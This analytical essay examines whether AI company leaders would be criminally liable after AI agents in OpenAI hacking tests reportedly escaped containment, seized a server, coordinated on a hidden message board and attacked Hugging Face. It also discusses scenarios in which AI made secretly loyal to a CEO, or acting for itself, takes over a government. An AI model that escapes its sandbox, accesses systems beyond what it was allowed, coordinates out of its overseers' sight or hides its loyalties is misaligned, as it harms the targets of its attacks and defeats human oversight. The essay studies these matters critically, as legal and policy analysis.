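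But replacing the words also adds what is missing, because the law treats an employee as a person who can be guilty and an AI agent as software. The agent's written reasoning therefore doesn't count as anybody's knowledge. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm told the same hearing the attack had exposed gaps in the law. He suggested amending the CFAA to let people sue a developer whose agent attacks them. The Act already allows some victims to sue, but only over a violation of the Act, and it expressly rules out suits for negligently designed software. So Ohm and Bailey seem to agree about the present law, but Ohm wants to change it.

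Ohm's comparison is also of little use in judging OpenAI's leaders. If 700 employees had attacked Hugging Face without telling Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the employees would be guilty and the company probably would be too. Altman would not be guilty unless prosecutors could show that he had ordered the attack or knowingly helped with it.

### Does it become knowing if it happens again?

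Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that the first developer whose agents hack somebody can say it didn't know they were capable of it, but that nobody can say so after the second, third or fourth time. Kajunju said a further attack would be "at a minimum knowing".

Many more reports have appeared since July. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which the law firm filed for a group of nonprofits, collects several from the news. According to the news stories it cites, AI agents using OpenAI's models allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database, and Anthropic's models made a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data.

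According to Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The number is hard to interpret because, as Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out, the Guardian's report of the claim doesn't explain what the incidents were. An agent that briefly reaches a web page it shouldn't is much less alarming than one that steals passwords.

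Kajunju's argument works only for intrusions that began after the company had learned of earlier ones, so the date of an intrusion matters more than the date it was reported in the news. If an agent entered a database in June and the company discovered this in September by searching old records, the intrusion is not evidence of what the company knew in July.

Even then, knowing that agents *can* break into computers is different from being practically certain that they will. If each test has a 1% chance of ending in a break-in, one is very unlikely when an executive approves a single test. But an executive who approves 500 tests should expect about five break-ins, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. As with the battery fires, it is unsettled whether near-certainty across many tests counts as knowledge.

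A hacking charge would also be difficult to prove, because an executive who expects that some agent will one day enter some computer doesn't yet know the facts that make any particular access unauthorised. Kajunju acknowledged that applying the CFAA to these cases could be complicated. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of recklessness than of this knowledge, because recklessness only requires awareness of a substantial risk.

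### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

- In late May, agents in training got onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. An internal team saw some of this, and also saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were again using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
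- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and went on to exploit a flaw that nobody had previously known about.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But its staff had identified a message board eight days earlier, so either nobody told those leaders or they didn't understand what they were told. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

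The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is harsher, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring such signs would roughly amount to recklessness, and missing them to negligence.

The best evidence of recklessness is the restart on 7 July. Staff had discovered two days earlier that the agents' test environment contained a badly compromised server, and the models hadn't changed since. OpenAI also had a way to reduce the danger. The test involved switching off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, but it didn't rule out monitoring. OpenAI has an automatic review system in which a second model checks an agent's risky actions. When OpenAI later tried this system on records from the attack, it found that the system would have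 flagged most of the dangerous actions.

On the other hand, OpenAI responded to the warnings by repairing the server, removing the shared credential and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. People who fix every hole they know about before restarting a test may honestly believe that it is safe. If so, they underestimated the risk, which is negligence at worst. Earlier escapes that did no serious harm may also have made another seem acceptable, just as NASA came to accept O-ring damage after shuttles flew safely with it. There is also no public evidence of wilful blindness.

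Whether the restart was negligent depends on what a reasonable company would have expected. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that another month's pause would have cost OpenAI $5 million and that a break-in would do $200 million of harm. If the chance of a break-in was 1%, the expected harm was $2 million and restarting was reasonable. If the events of May and June should have raised that estimate to 10%, the expected harm was $20 million and OpenAI should have waited. California puts so much weight on the earlier escapes because each one makes the next easier to foresee.

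A civil court could well find negligence on these facts. Recklessness is also plausible, but it depends on what the people who restarted the tests had heard and understood, which only internal messages or testimony can show.

Neither finding would make the breach a hacking crime, because federal law has no offence of negligently or recklessly breaking into a computer. Whether decisions like these lead to criminal charges depends partly on luck. If the agents had shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the same decisions could have led to felony charges of manslaughter or negligent homicide.

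### The civil suits

A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its commercial company and up to 100 others not yet identified. Unlike Florida's civil suit, California's doesn't name Altman. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants civil penalties and a court order. It can win on both claims without proving that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face.

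The complaint nevertheless uses the language of intent. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and "deliberately" omitted protections while testing them. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested models with dangerous hacking skills and switched some safeguards off, but it could have done both without knowing that the agents would attack Hugging Face. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence, because an attack can be foreseeable to a reasonable company even if nobody at OpenAI foresaw it.

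Knowledge of a hazard can still matter in a nuisance case. When Californian cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, the appeals court in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) looked for evidence that the companies had actually known the paint was dangerous when they promoted it for use inside homes. It didn't matter whether they knew which children would fall ill. California's lawyers may therefore be able to prove the knowledge they need for a nuisance claim without getting closer to a CFAA conviction.

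The state and OpenAI also disagree about how the company found out. California says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that its own alert started the investigation and that it then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, the agents had entered and left Hugging Face's systems days before OpenAI knew.

The allegations about OpenAI's public statements are closer to the kinds of crime that executives commit. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes allegations of deceptive safety claims, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict control with constant oversight. People normally approve what a company tells the public, whereas an AI agent can break into a computer without any human knowing. Prosecutors could charge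 fraud if a leader gave investors that assurance to raise money, knowing it was false, though California hasn't alleged this.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Companies often dispute how much they must hand over, and a thin response isn't in itself a crime. But Joe Sullivan's conviction over a breach at Uber showed that a leader who hides a breach from investigators can commit a felony even if they didn't cause it. OpenAI did announce its role a day after discovering it, which counts in its favour.

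In a reply quoted by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it could weaken OpenAI's defence against a negligence claim, because a danger every major lab has identified is one OpenAI could have foreseen.

#### The suit under California's computer crime law

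Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit legal group, has brought its own suit over the breach. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which is part of the penal code but also allows civil suits. Under another California rule, in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

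This rule stops OpenAI from winning just by repeating that no human directed the agents. OpenAI can still argue about causation and foreseeability, and LASST must still prove its case. The computer crime law mostly covers people who act "knowingly" and without permission. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the access, the company can say that LASST has failed to prove part of the offence. That isn't obviously the same as blaming the AI, though LASST could answer that it's the same excuse in different words. The rule is new enough that either argument might succeed.

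Because the rule applies only to civil suits, it can't help anyone prosecute OpenAI or its leaders.

#### The suit against five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their suit uses the same unfair competition law as California's suit, but asks only for a court order. According to Platkin LLP's complaint, the five companies know that their systems don't consistently act as intended and that there is no reliable way to control them.

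Much of the evidence in the complaint's opening pages comes from the companies' own leaders. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go very badly at about 25%, and Elon Musk has compared building AI to summoning a demon. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has written about the need to keep humanity in control.

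After these remarks, none of the leaders could convincingly claim that they had never thought about the dangers of AI. But recklessness means disregarding a particular risk, and a warning about human extinction doesn't show that anyone knew a server in a test environment was insecure. A car manufacturer's chief executive who says that road accidents kill a million people a year hasn't admitted to knowing that one model has faulty brakes. Treating general warnings as confessions would also give leaders a reason to stop issuing them, which would leave the public worse informed.

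### Can a company's safety culture make it reckless?

Different people at OpenAI saw different warning signs. One team saw agents on the internet in May, the staff on call saw a message board in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July incident say they didn't understand what was going on. Perhaps no one person knew enough to be reckless, but Krook proposes a way to hold the company responsible anyway.

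The proposal is based on an Australian idea called systems intentionality, under which a company's systems, policies and practices reveal its state of mind. Krook argues that a technology company with a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no process for testing its products has a reckless state of mind, whatever any individual was thinking. Krook acknowledges that adopting this approach would require changes to both civil and criminal law.

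The Australian case that Krook cites, *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), is a strong example of the idea. A college had two checks that protected students from running up debts for courses they would never really take. It dropped both, knowing what they were for, and enrolments rose. The High Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and an executive who had known about the risk was also liable. The case was civil, but the college's system was good evidence of what it was willing to accept, because someone had deliberately changed it.

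The idea fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI had sandboxes, a monitoring tool, staff on call and a procedure for handling incidents. These defences failed, but having weak defences is different from having none. OpenAI did deliberately remove some safeguards, as the college did, but its stated reason was to measure what its models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them. A court would count that purpose in OpenAI's favour when deciding whether the risk was justified.

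It is also hard to infer recklessness from a bad safety culture, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk and a bad culture often prevents people from becoming aware of one. If the May team's report never reached the people who restarted the tests in July, that is evidence of a poor reporting system. Calling the company reckless on that basis would treat negligence as recklessness without showing that anyone had consciously disregarded a risk. The agents' escape doesn't by itself prove that the culture was bad either. To judge the culture fairly, a court would need evidence from before the accident, such as warnings from staff, cancelled reviews or targets that rewarded speed over safety. California alleges, and says it will prove, that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

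OpenAI could also compare itself with its rivals. Krook notes that under English law, professionals generally aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If this is normal practice, OpenAI may not have departed far from it. But the practice also has to make sense, and a court could decide that the whole industry was careless.

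American courts have occasionally done something similar to what Krook wants. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. If one clerk knew about a customer's cash withdrawals and another knew that the bank had to report them, the bank was treated as knowing both. The same approach would combine the sightings at OpenAI in May and June with the decision to restart in July. But other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty intention by combining what several innocent people knew. Even collectively, OpenAI's employees don't seem to have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

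Krook's proposal might give companies a reason to improve their reporting, which could justify changing the law. It has little bearing on whether leaders would knowingly commit serious crimes, because it is designed to convict companies when no individual had a guilty mind. Evidence about a company's culture is relevant to a leader only if the leader knew what that culture was producing. If an executive heard that agents were escaping and then set a rule that nobody could stop a test before a product launch, prosecutors wouldn't need a theory of corporate minds to call that executive reckless.

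### What would change the answer

On the public evidence, the breach wasn't a hacking crime by any known person. OpenAI was most likely negligent, and someone there may have been reckless. The table lists facts that would support a more serious finding. Any of them could emerge from an email or a witness.

| Change in mental state | What would show it | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| From blameless accident to negligence | A reasonable developer would have kept the tests closed after 5 July, or watched them much more closely | OpenAI restarted them on 7 July and concedes that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response |
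| From negligence to recklessness | Someone with the power to stop the tests understood that agents might get out and attack outsiders, and had no good reason to continue | Some staff knew about earlier escapes; OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't grasp their significance |
| From recklessness to wilful blindness | Someone was fairly sure that agents were attacking outsiders, and cancelled monitoring or told staff not to investigate | No evidence |
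| From recklessness to knowledge | Someone knew that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and kept them working there | No evidence; OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July |
| From knowledge to purpose | Someone told the agents to attack Hugging Face, or set up the test so that they would | No evidence; OpenAI says that no human directed the attack |

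## Would leaders break the law if AI put them beyond punishment?

Prison, fines and dismissal deter people only if somebody will still have the power to impose them. An executive who hides a fraud for years can still go to prison, because the courts will be there when it is discovered. Someone who tries to take control of the government may face punishment only if the attempt fails, because if it succeeds, the prosecutors and judges would answer to the offender.

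Several researchers think advanced AI could give the head of an AI company a real chance of succeeding. There is no public evidence that any company head has tried, so the researchers can rely only on arguments, rough guesses and fictional scenarios.

### How good do the odds have to be?

Call the value of winning *V*, the loss on failure *L* and the chance of success *q*. An attempt brings an expected gain of *q* × *V* and an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*. The gain is larger, so the attempt pays, if

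*q > L / (V + L)*

Both *V* and *L* are changes from the person's present position, so a billionaire's *V* leaves out everything that money already buys.

If failure means a loss of 10 and winning is worth 10, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 50%. If winning is worth 100, the threshold drops to about 9%, and if it is worth 1,000, to about 1%. Heavier punishment doesn't help much. When winning is worth 100, doubling the loss to 20 raises the threshold only to about 17%, and getting it back to 50% would take a loss of 100, as large as the prize. Courts can take only a person's money, freedom and, for a few offences, life, but there is no obvious limit to how much someone might value control of the future.

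This has hardly mattered until now, because a chief executive's chance of taking over a rich democracy was surely so far below 1% that no deterrent was needed.

Two changes to the example would each roughly halve the 9% threshold, making an attempt more tempting. The first is that half of failed attempts go unnoticed, which cuts the expected loss on failure from 10 to 5. The second is that obeying the law also brings a loss. A chief executive who expects the government to take over the company might lose 5 by doing nothing, so an attempt only needs an expected result better than a loss of 5.

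### Conscience and the wish not to rule

The formula's biggest omission is conscience. Most people wouldn't overthrow a democracy even if they were certain to get away with it. Someone who succeeded would avoid prison but could still feel guilty. If guilt would lower the value of an attempt by *C* whether it succeeded or failed, the threshold becomes (*L* + *C*) / (*V* + *L*). The table starts from a *V* of 100 and an *L* of 10.

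| Change to the numbers | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The loss on failure doubles to 20 | 17% |
| Half of failed attempts go unnoticed | 5% |
| Obeying the law would cost 5 | 5% |
| Conscience costs 10 | 18% |
| Conscience costs 50 | 55% |
| Conscience costs 100 | 100% |

A leader's moral objections can therefore protect the public even when the leader can't be punished. In the vignette surveys, people who strongly objected to a crime gave little weight to the size of the penalty. But they were imagining price-fixing and pollution, which are easier to recognise as wrong than a crime meant to save the world from someone else.

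The value of winning can also be zero or negative, because plenty of people would hate to run a country. They wouldn't be tempted even if success were certain. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power a few AI companies had acquired "almost by accident". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he ranks AI companies themselves as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. These remarks are a mildly reassuring sign that he doesn't want such power, but they are easy to make, and a leader who did want it would have good reason to make them too. The same applies to similar statements by the heads of other companies.

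The formula also treats the attempt as a single bet at known odds. A real attempt would probably take years, and the leader could stop or get caught at many points. Nobody could know the chance of success in advance, and a founder who has often succeeded against long odds might overestimate it.

### What AI changes

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how AI could raise that chance. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

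More than 200 coups, or illegal seizures of power by a small group, succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any of them were in mature democracies. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and most soldiers in a democracy are loyal to its institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. In AXRP episode *46* (2025), Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A minority can therefore win by convincing everyone else that it has already won, but its coup collapses if nobody believes it.

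The Forethought report argues that AI could remove the need for all this cooperation in three ways:

- An organisation could replace its staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. A head of state might demand this of military robots, for instance.
- AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve everyone. The report considers senior people at AI companies the likeliest to arrange this.
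- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan everyone else.

The head of an AI company has better access to the technology than a president, but a president has other advantages. Davidson points out that a president can openly demand loyal machines and claim a legal right to them, while a company head would have to keep their loyalty secret. Someone might discover it years later with a better test.

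### A fictional takeover

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published Alex Kastner's story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The story borrows its setting from "AI 2027", a scenario by the same forecasting group.

The story takes place at an invented company, OpenBrain, in 2027 and 2028. The chief executive founded it to cure cancer and fix the climate, though he also likes being in control. AI already does most of the company's research. He realises that the government will soon start paying attention to the technology, and fears that officials will panic, push him aside and misuse it. So he has the company's AI make its successors secretly loyal to him, and puts off deciding whether to use that loyalty. By the time the government starts supervising the company, the company's AI systems are already loyal to him.

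He takes power without an armed coup. The AI improves his speeches and public image, quietly hinders his opponents and helps persuade the government to merge rival projects into his. By the end, the president is a figurehead, and the public has gradually accepted the arrangement, partly because life is getting better.

Kastner makes four assumptions:

- Developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend.
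- It is still hard to check what goals a system has, so nobody notices the secret loyalty.
- One company and one country are far ahead of the rest.
- The chief executive is hungry for power and takes it when the chance comes.

He admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because developers who can't check a system's goals will struggle to know whether they have set them correctly. Many safety researchers doubt the first. He leaves readers to decide how plausible the fourth is and says that any resemblance to real people is coincidental. The story therefore shows what a chief executive who wanted to do this might achieve if the other three assumptions held, but it can't be evidence that one would do it.

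Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI doesn't seize power for itself first. The figures would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups. The project doesn't say how much of the range comes from disagreement about the technology and how much from disagreement about the people in charge.

Davidson is more open about how he got his number. He told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a summary of another interview with him, gives an estimate of 10% over the next 30 years. His estimate covers coups by presidents as well as by companies. He thought some outcomes were fairly likely, such as company heads using AI to gain a bit more influence. But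 he doubted that a leader would do something truly egregious before anyone put checks in place, and that it would then work. Giving each of these two steps a 40% chance produces 16%, which he treated as roughly in line with his 10%.

The answer from that method depends heavily on one's view of the leaders. Someone who gives the first step only a 5% chance, and otherwise agrees with Davidson, gets 2%.

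### Does the record of ordinary executives settle it?

People who think executives rarely commit felonies should find the scenario far-fetched. By the rough calculation for large public companies, about 7% of chief executives knowingly start a fraud over a seven-year period, and most of them are inflating profits, which is far less serious than ending a democracy. Companies have backed coups before, but Davidson says this was rare and usually involved rich American firms in very poor countries, the original "banana republics". He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. The heads of AI companies would also be risking very comfortable lives.

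This is a fair starting point, but the record is less informative than it looks. Arms manufacturers make the weapons but the army has the soldiers, so no manufacturer's boss ever had a realistic chance to seize power, and we can't tell whether any would have taken it. The Forethought report suggests that many people would consider seizing power only if they found themselves able to. If so, a leader who would seize power could still have a clean record until the opportunity arrives.

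The record of people who did have the opportunity is worrying. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that military coups have been common where people can get away with them. He also cited Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez won office and began removing the checks on his power. These examples have the opposite bias, though, because historians write about the generals who seized power and mostly ignore those who could have but didn't. Generals in unstable states may also be quite different from software executives.

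#### Accomplices

A would-be dictator normally needs a lot of help, and helpers refuse or talk. Three of Sam Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues testified against him over financial crimes, which are less serious than a coup. Davidson says hundreds of people work on a leading AI model, so anyone who tampered with it for private ends would risk being noticed and reported. If a company told its staff to keep quiet about a coup, newspapers would very quickly report it.

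But AI may take over the accomplices' work. If AI systems do the research, one person could give an order that no human colleague hears. This is the strongest reason to think that the past is a poor guide. In the surveys, fear of colleagues' disapproval was among the most effective deterrents, and a leader giving orders to AI systems might face none from them. The argument may not fully apply, since developers can design AI systems to refuse illegal orders. There would also still be people elsewhere in the company, in the government and at rival firms. Even Kastner's chief executive relies on a few compliant employees, although they don't know what they are helping with.

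#### Persuasion

The scenario also depends on persuasion being very powerful. One critic accepted that slanted media and subtle sabotage could make a chief executive more likely to become dictator, but doubted that they could raise the chance more than about tenfold, for example from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Political rivals would work hard against the chief executive, and they would probably notice if the balance of power shifted suddenly. The critic compared the AI to TikTok, which influences what huge numbers of people see but could hardly have chosen a president.

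Kastner's defenders answered that the AI in the story tailors its influence to each individual and coordinates millions of copies. The critic then accepted that an AI vastly better than any human at politics would probably succeed, so the remaining disagreement is whether such an AI will exist soon. Davidson mentioned a Reddit experiment in which, as he remembered it, AI-written arguments were among the most persuasive on the forum. But changing a stranger's mind in an online argument is much easier than getting a general or a senator to give up power. Davidson expected AI to become skilled at long-range political strategy later than at coding, because political strategy is harder to practise with quick, reliable feedback.

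Gaining control of weapons wouldn't necessarily be easier. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems, with contractors and security staff checking them for foreign interference. He thinks it might be impossible for one company to secretly control them all.

#### An AI that wins for itself

A leader who deploys a secretly loyal AI has to trust that it really is loyal. Kastner notes that a takeover by a chief executive with obedient AI would look the same from outside as one by an AI that was using the chief executive and planned to discard him later.

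This could deter someone whom prison doesn't. Suppose *V* is 100, *L* is 10, and an attempt carries a 5% chance of the AI taking over for itself, which the leader would count as a loss of 1,000. The chance of success needed then rises from 9% to about 54%. Davidson was only partly convinced by this argument. A leader who was going to release the same AI anyway would already be running most of that risk, so only the extra risk from the attempt counts. If the attempt adds half a percentage point to the risk, the chance of success needed is about 14%. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster and further than a cautious company would, so leaders who take the danger seriously have more reason to hold back.

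#### Small steps and good intentions

The comparison with ordinary felonies assumes that the leader faces a recognisable choice between obeying the law and overthrowing the government. The chief executive in Kastner's story never quite faces that choice, but wants an option in case officials behave badly and then finds reasons to use it. The accounting frauds that began with one optimistic figure grew in much the same way. The Forethought report adds that some misuse of AI to gain power would shade into legal activities such as lobbying. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version in which voters go along because they are getting rich, while a handful of people come to make the important decisions.

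Breaking the law in small steps makes it easier to start and to deny everything afterwards, which lowers the expected loss on failure. But small steps also take time and give other people more chances to notice. A leader's excuse may also satisfy investigators without easing his own conscience. For example, a leader who has secretly made an AI system loyal to himself and then tells the government that it is loyal to nobody knows that he is lying.

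The motive can also feel noble. Bankman-Fried's mission was to give his fortune away, and a leader who thinks humanity's survival is at stake has an even grander excuse. Such a leader needn't enjoy power to be tempted, because *V* depends on what would happen otherwise. If a reckless rival or a hostile state would win instead, taking control first can seem like a duty.

The founders of OpenAI discussed this danger in its early years. In an email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he and others shared the worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) Sutskever then objected to a structure for OpenAI in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". The email shows how each side's fear of the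 other can become a reason to want control, and that a colleague was willing to object in writing. It isn't evidence that Musk or Hassabis wanted to be a dictator.

### Would it be treason?

The essay *AI Labs Wouldn't be Convicted of Treason or Sedition* argues that building AI that could let a company head overthrow the government isn't already a crime. When a reader asked who had ever thought it was, the author replied that gaining more power than the government seemed like something that shouldn't be allowed.

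The essay begins with people in the industry who say openly that they want to build AI powerful enough to disrupt governments. The First Amendment protects even advocacy of lawbreaking unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. In one Supreme Court case the essay cites, an antiwar protester shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", and the Court held that this was too indefinite to punish. Statements about a technology that may arrive in several years are even less likely to be punishable.

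Treason means waging war against the United States or helping its enemies. A conviction requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act, and according to the essay, there have been fewer than a dozen convictions in American history. Seditious conspiracy, an agreement to overthrow or resist the government by force, is easier to prove, but prosecutors must still prove a clear agreement. The Supreme Court has warned against building a conspiracy case by "piling inference upon inference". A company that trains a powerful model to sell hasn't agreed to attack anybody, even if its staff know that someone could misuse the model.

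The essay is right that building AI while knowing it could help to overthrow a government is very different from intending to overthrow one. But that argument doesn't apply to a leader who actually tries to seize power, because that leader would have the intent that the developers lack.

Even then, these laws fit the AI scenarios badly. A conspiracy takes at least two people, and the law treats an AI agent as software, so a leader who had help only from AI agents couldn't be guilty of seditious conspiracy. That crime also requires a plan to use force, which a takeover by persuasion, like the one in Kastner's story, wouldn't involve. The two-witness rule would make treason very hard to prove against someone who had acted without human help. A separate federal law against rebellion and insurrection doesn't require an accomplice, but a court would have to decide whether a bloodless takeover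 counted as either. Sympathetic politicians could also cancel a sentence for any of these offences if they came to power. Donald Trump's clemency over the attack on the Capitol included people convicted of seditious conspiracy.

More ordinary crimes would be easier to prove. A company head who sold the government an AI system while hiding whom it would really obey could face charges of fraud or of making false statements to a federal agency. One who deliberately used AI to break into military computers would be guilty of hacking. Each is a felony and would count as a serious crime knowingly committed, whether or not the takeover succeeded.

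The Forethought report warns that one of the earliest steps, giving an AI system a secret loyalty, may not itself be illegal. If a chief executive did this to systems used only inside the company, and had not yet lied to anyone about it, prosecutors might have no crime to charge. The threat of punishment would then begin only later, when the leader might already have a good chance of succeeding.

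## What would deter the leaders of AI companies?

Punishment deters a chief executive only if someone is likely to notice the crime, prove it and impose a severe penalty. Most proposals for AI companies are meant to make detection or conviction more likely, or penalties more severe. Others would make the crime harder to commit, which matters most when a leader could escape punishment by seizing power. Many of the proposals followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, so they address carelessness at least as much as knowing crimes.

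The earlier example can help compare these proposals. The executive would gain $20 million from a crime and faces an expected penalty of $18 million, so a proposal has to add more than $2 million to the expected penalty to deter the crime. The chances of detection and of conviction after detection are both 0.3, a sentence costs the executive $100 million, and losing their job and reputation costs $30 million.

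### Treating unsafe testing like drunk driving

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, thinks the leaders of AI companies would take more care if they knew they could lose all their money and spend much of their lives in prison. People go to jail for driving drunk, which everyone knows makes a crash much more likely. Baker wants the same standard for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers if they test dangerous systems without appropriate safeguards.

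Baker argues that existing laws would be enough if prosecutors used them, so his proposal mainly raises the chance of conviction. But existing laws cover only some of his examples. If an AI system hacked a city's traffic controls and people died in the crashes, a state prosecutor might be able to charge someone with manslaughter or negligent homicide. If it scrambled a bank's records beyond repair, there might be nobody to charge, because the hacking law requires a person to have entered the computer intentionally. Just Security makes a similar point about offences that require knowing or wilful conduct, where AI's unpredictability arguably shields the people who build it. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted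 for.

Inadequate AI testing is also harder to police than drunk driving. A driver who is over the limit commits a crime even if he gets home safely, and a breath test can prove it. There is no agreed standard for AI testing, so prosecutors would mostly have to wait for a disaster and then argue about what a sensible developer would have done. A chief executive who thinks a disaster is unlikely won't worry much about the sentence for causing one.

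Legislators could deal with this by writing simpler rules, such as a ban on hacking tests without live monitoring. Inspectors could check for compliance before anything went wrong, and a leader who told staff to ignore the rule would be breaking it knowingly.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap in the hacking law. It would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

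The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and set different liability tests for operators and developers. According to the Chinese-language summary by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable for knowing that an agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. That wording combines knowledge and recklessness, which criminal law normally treats as separate mental states. Before the announcement, Hawley described the bill more simply, saying that users would be liable for reckless deployment and AI companies for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

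The test for developers seems to have ended up easier for prosecutors to meet than recklessness. In 葉's summary, a developer is liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence. Most trials would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when they escaped, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could.

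Murphy says executives could go to prison. But unless the final law changes the usual rules, prosecutors would still need evidence of what the chief executive personally did or failed to do. Prosecutors also couldn't use the law against anyone for the July breach, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who thinks the CFAA doesn't cover these hacks, told Johnson that it was unclear whether amending it would help, since such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". A law written around one kind of software may become outdated. But the CFAA isn't neutral in its effects either, since an intrusion is a crime if an employee commits it, but no one may be criminally liable if an AI agent does the same thing. Congress could amend the law without naming AI by covering any software that chooses its own targets.

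If the bill worked, it would raise the chance of conviction, and doubling that chance was enough to deter the crime in the worked example. But the people convicted would often be negligent. The threat of prison can't make someone weigh a risk they haven't noticed, though it can make them look for risks, much as the responsible corporate officer doctrine does for food executives.

#### Would companies hide their accidents?

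Punishing accidents could lead companies to conceal them. Suppose the bill doubles the chance of conviction, but staff become afraid to write things down and companies report less, so the chance of detection falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The prison sentence then adds 0.2 × 0.6 × $100 million = $12 million to the expected penalty, and the loss of job and reputation adds 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million. The total is $18 million, the same as before the bill.

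The threat also gives executives more reason to hide accidents. A chief executive who reported an accident that nobody outside had noticed would already lose a job and reputation worth $30 million. If reporting it also brought a one-in-five chance of the $100 million sentence, the expected loss would rise to $50 million. The executives at Volkswagen and Uber show that people in that position can choose concealment.

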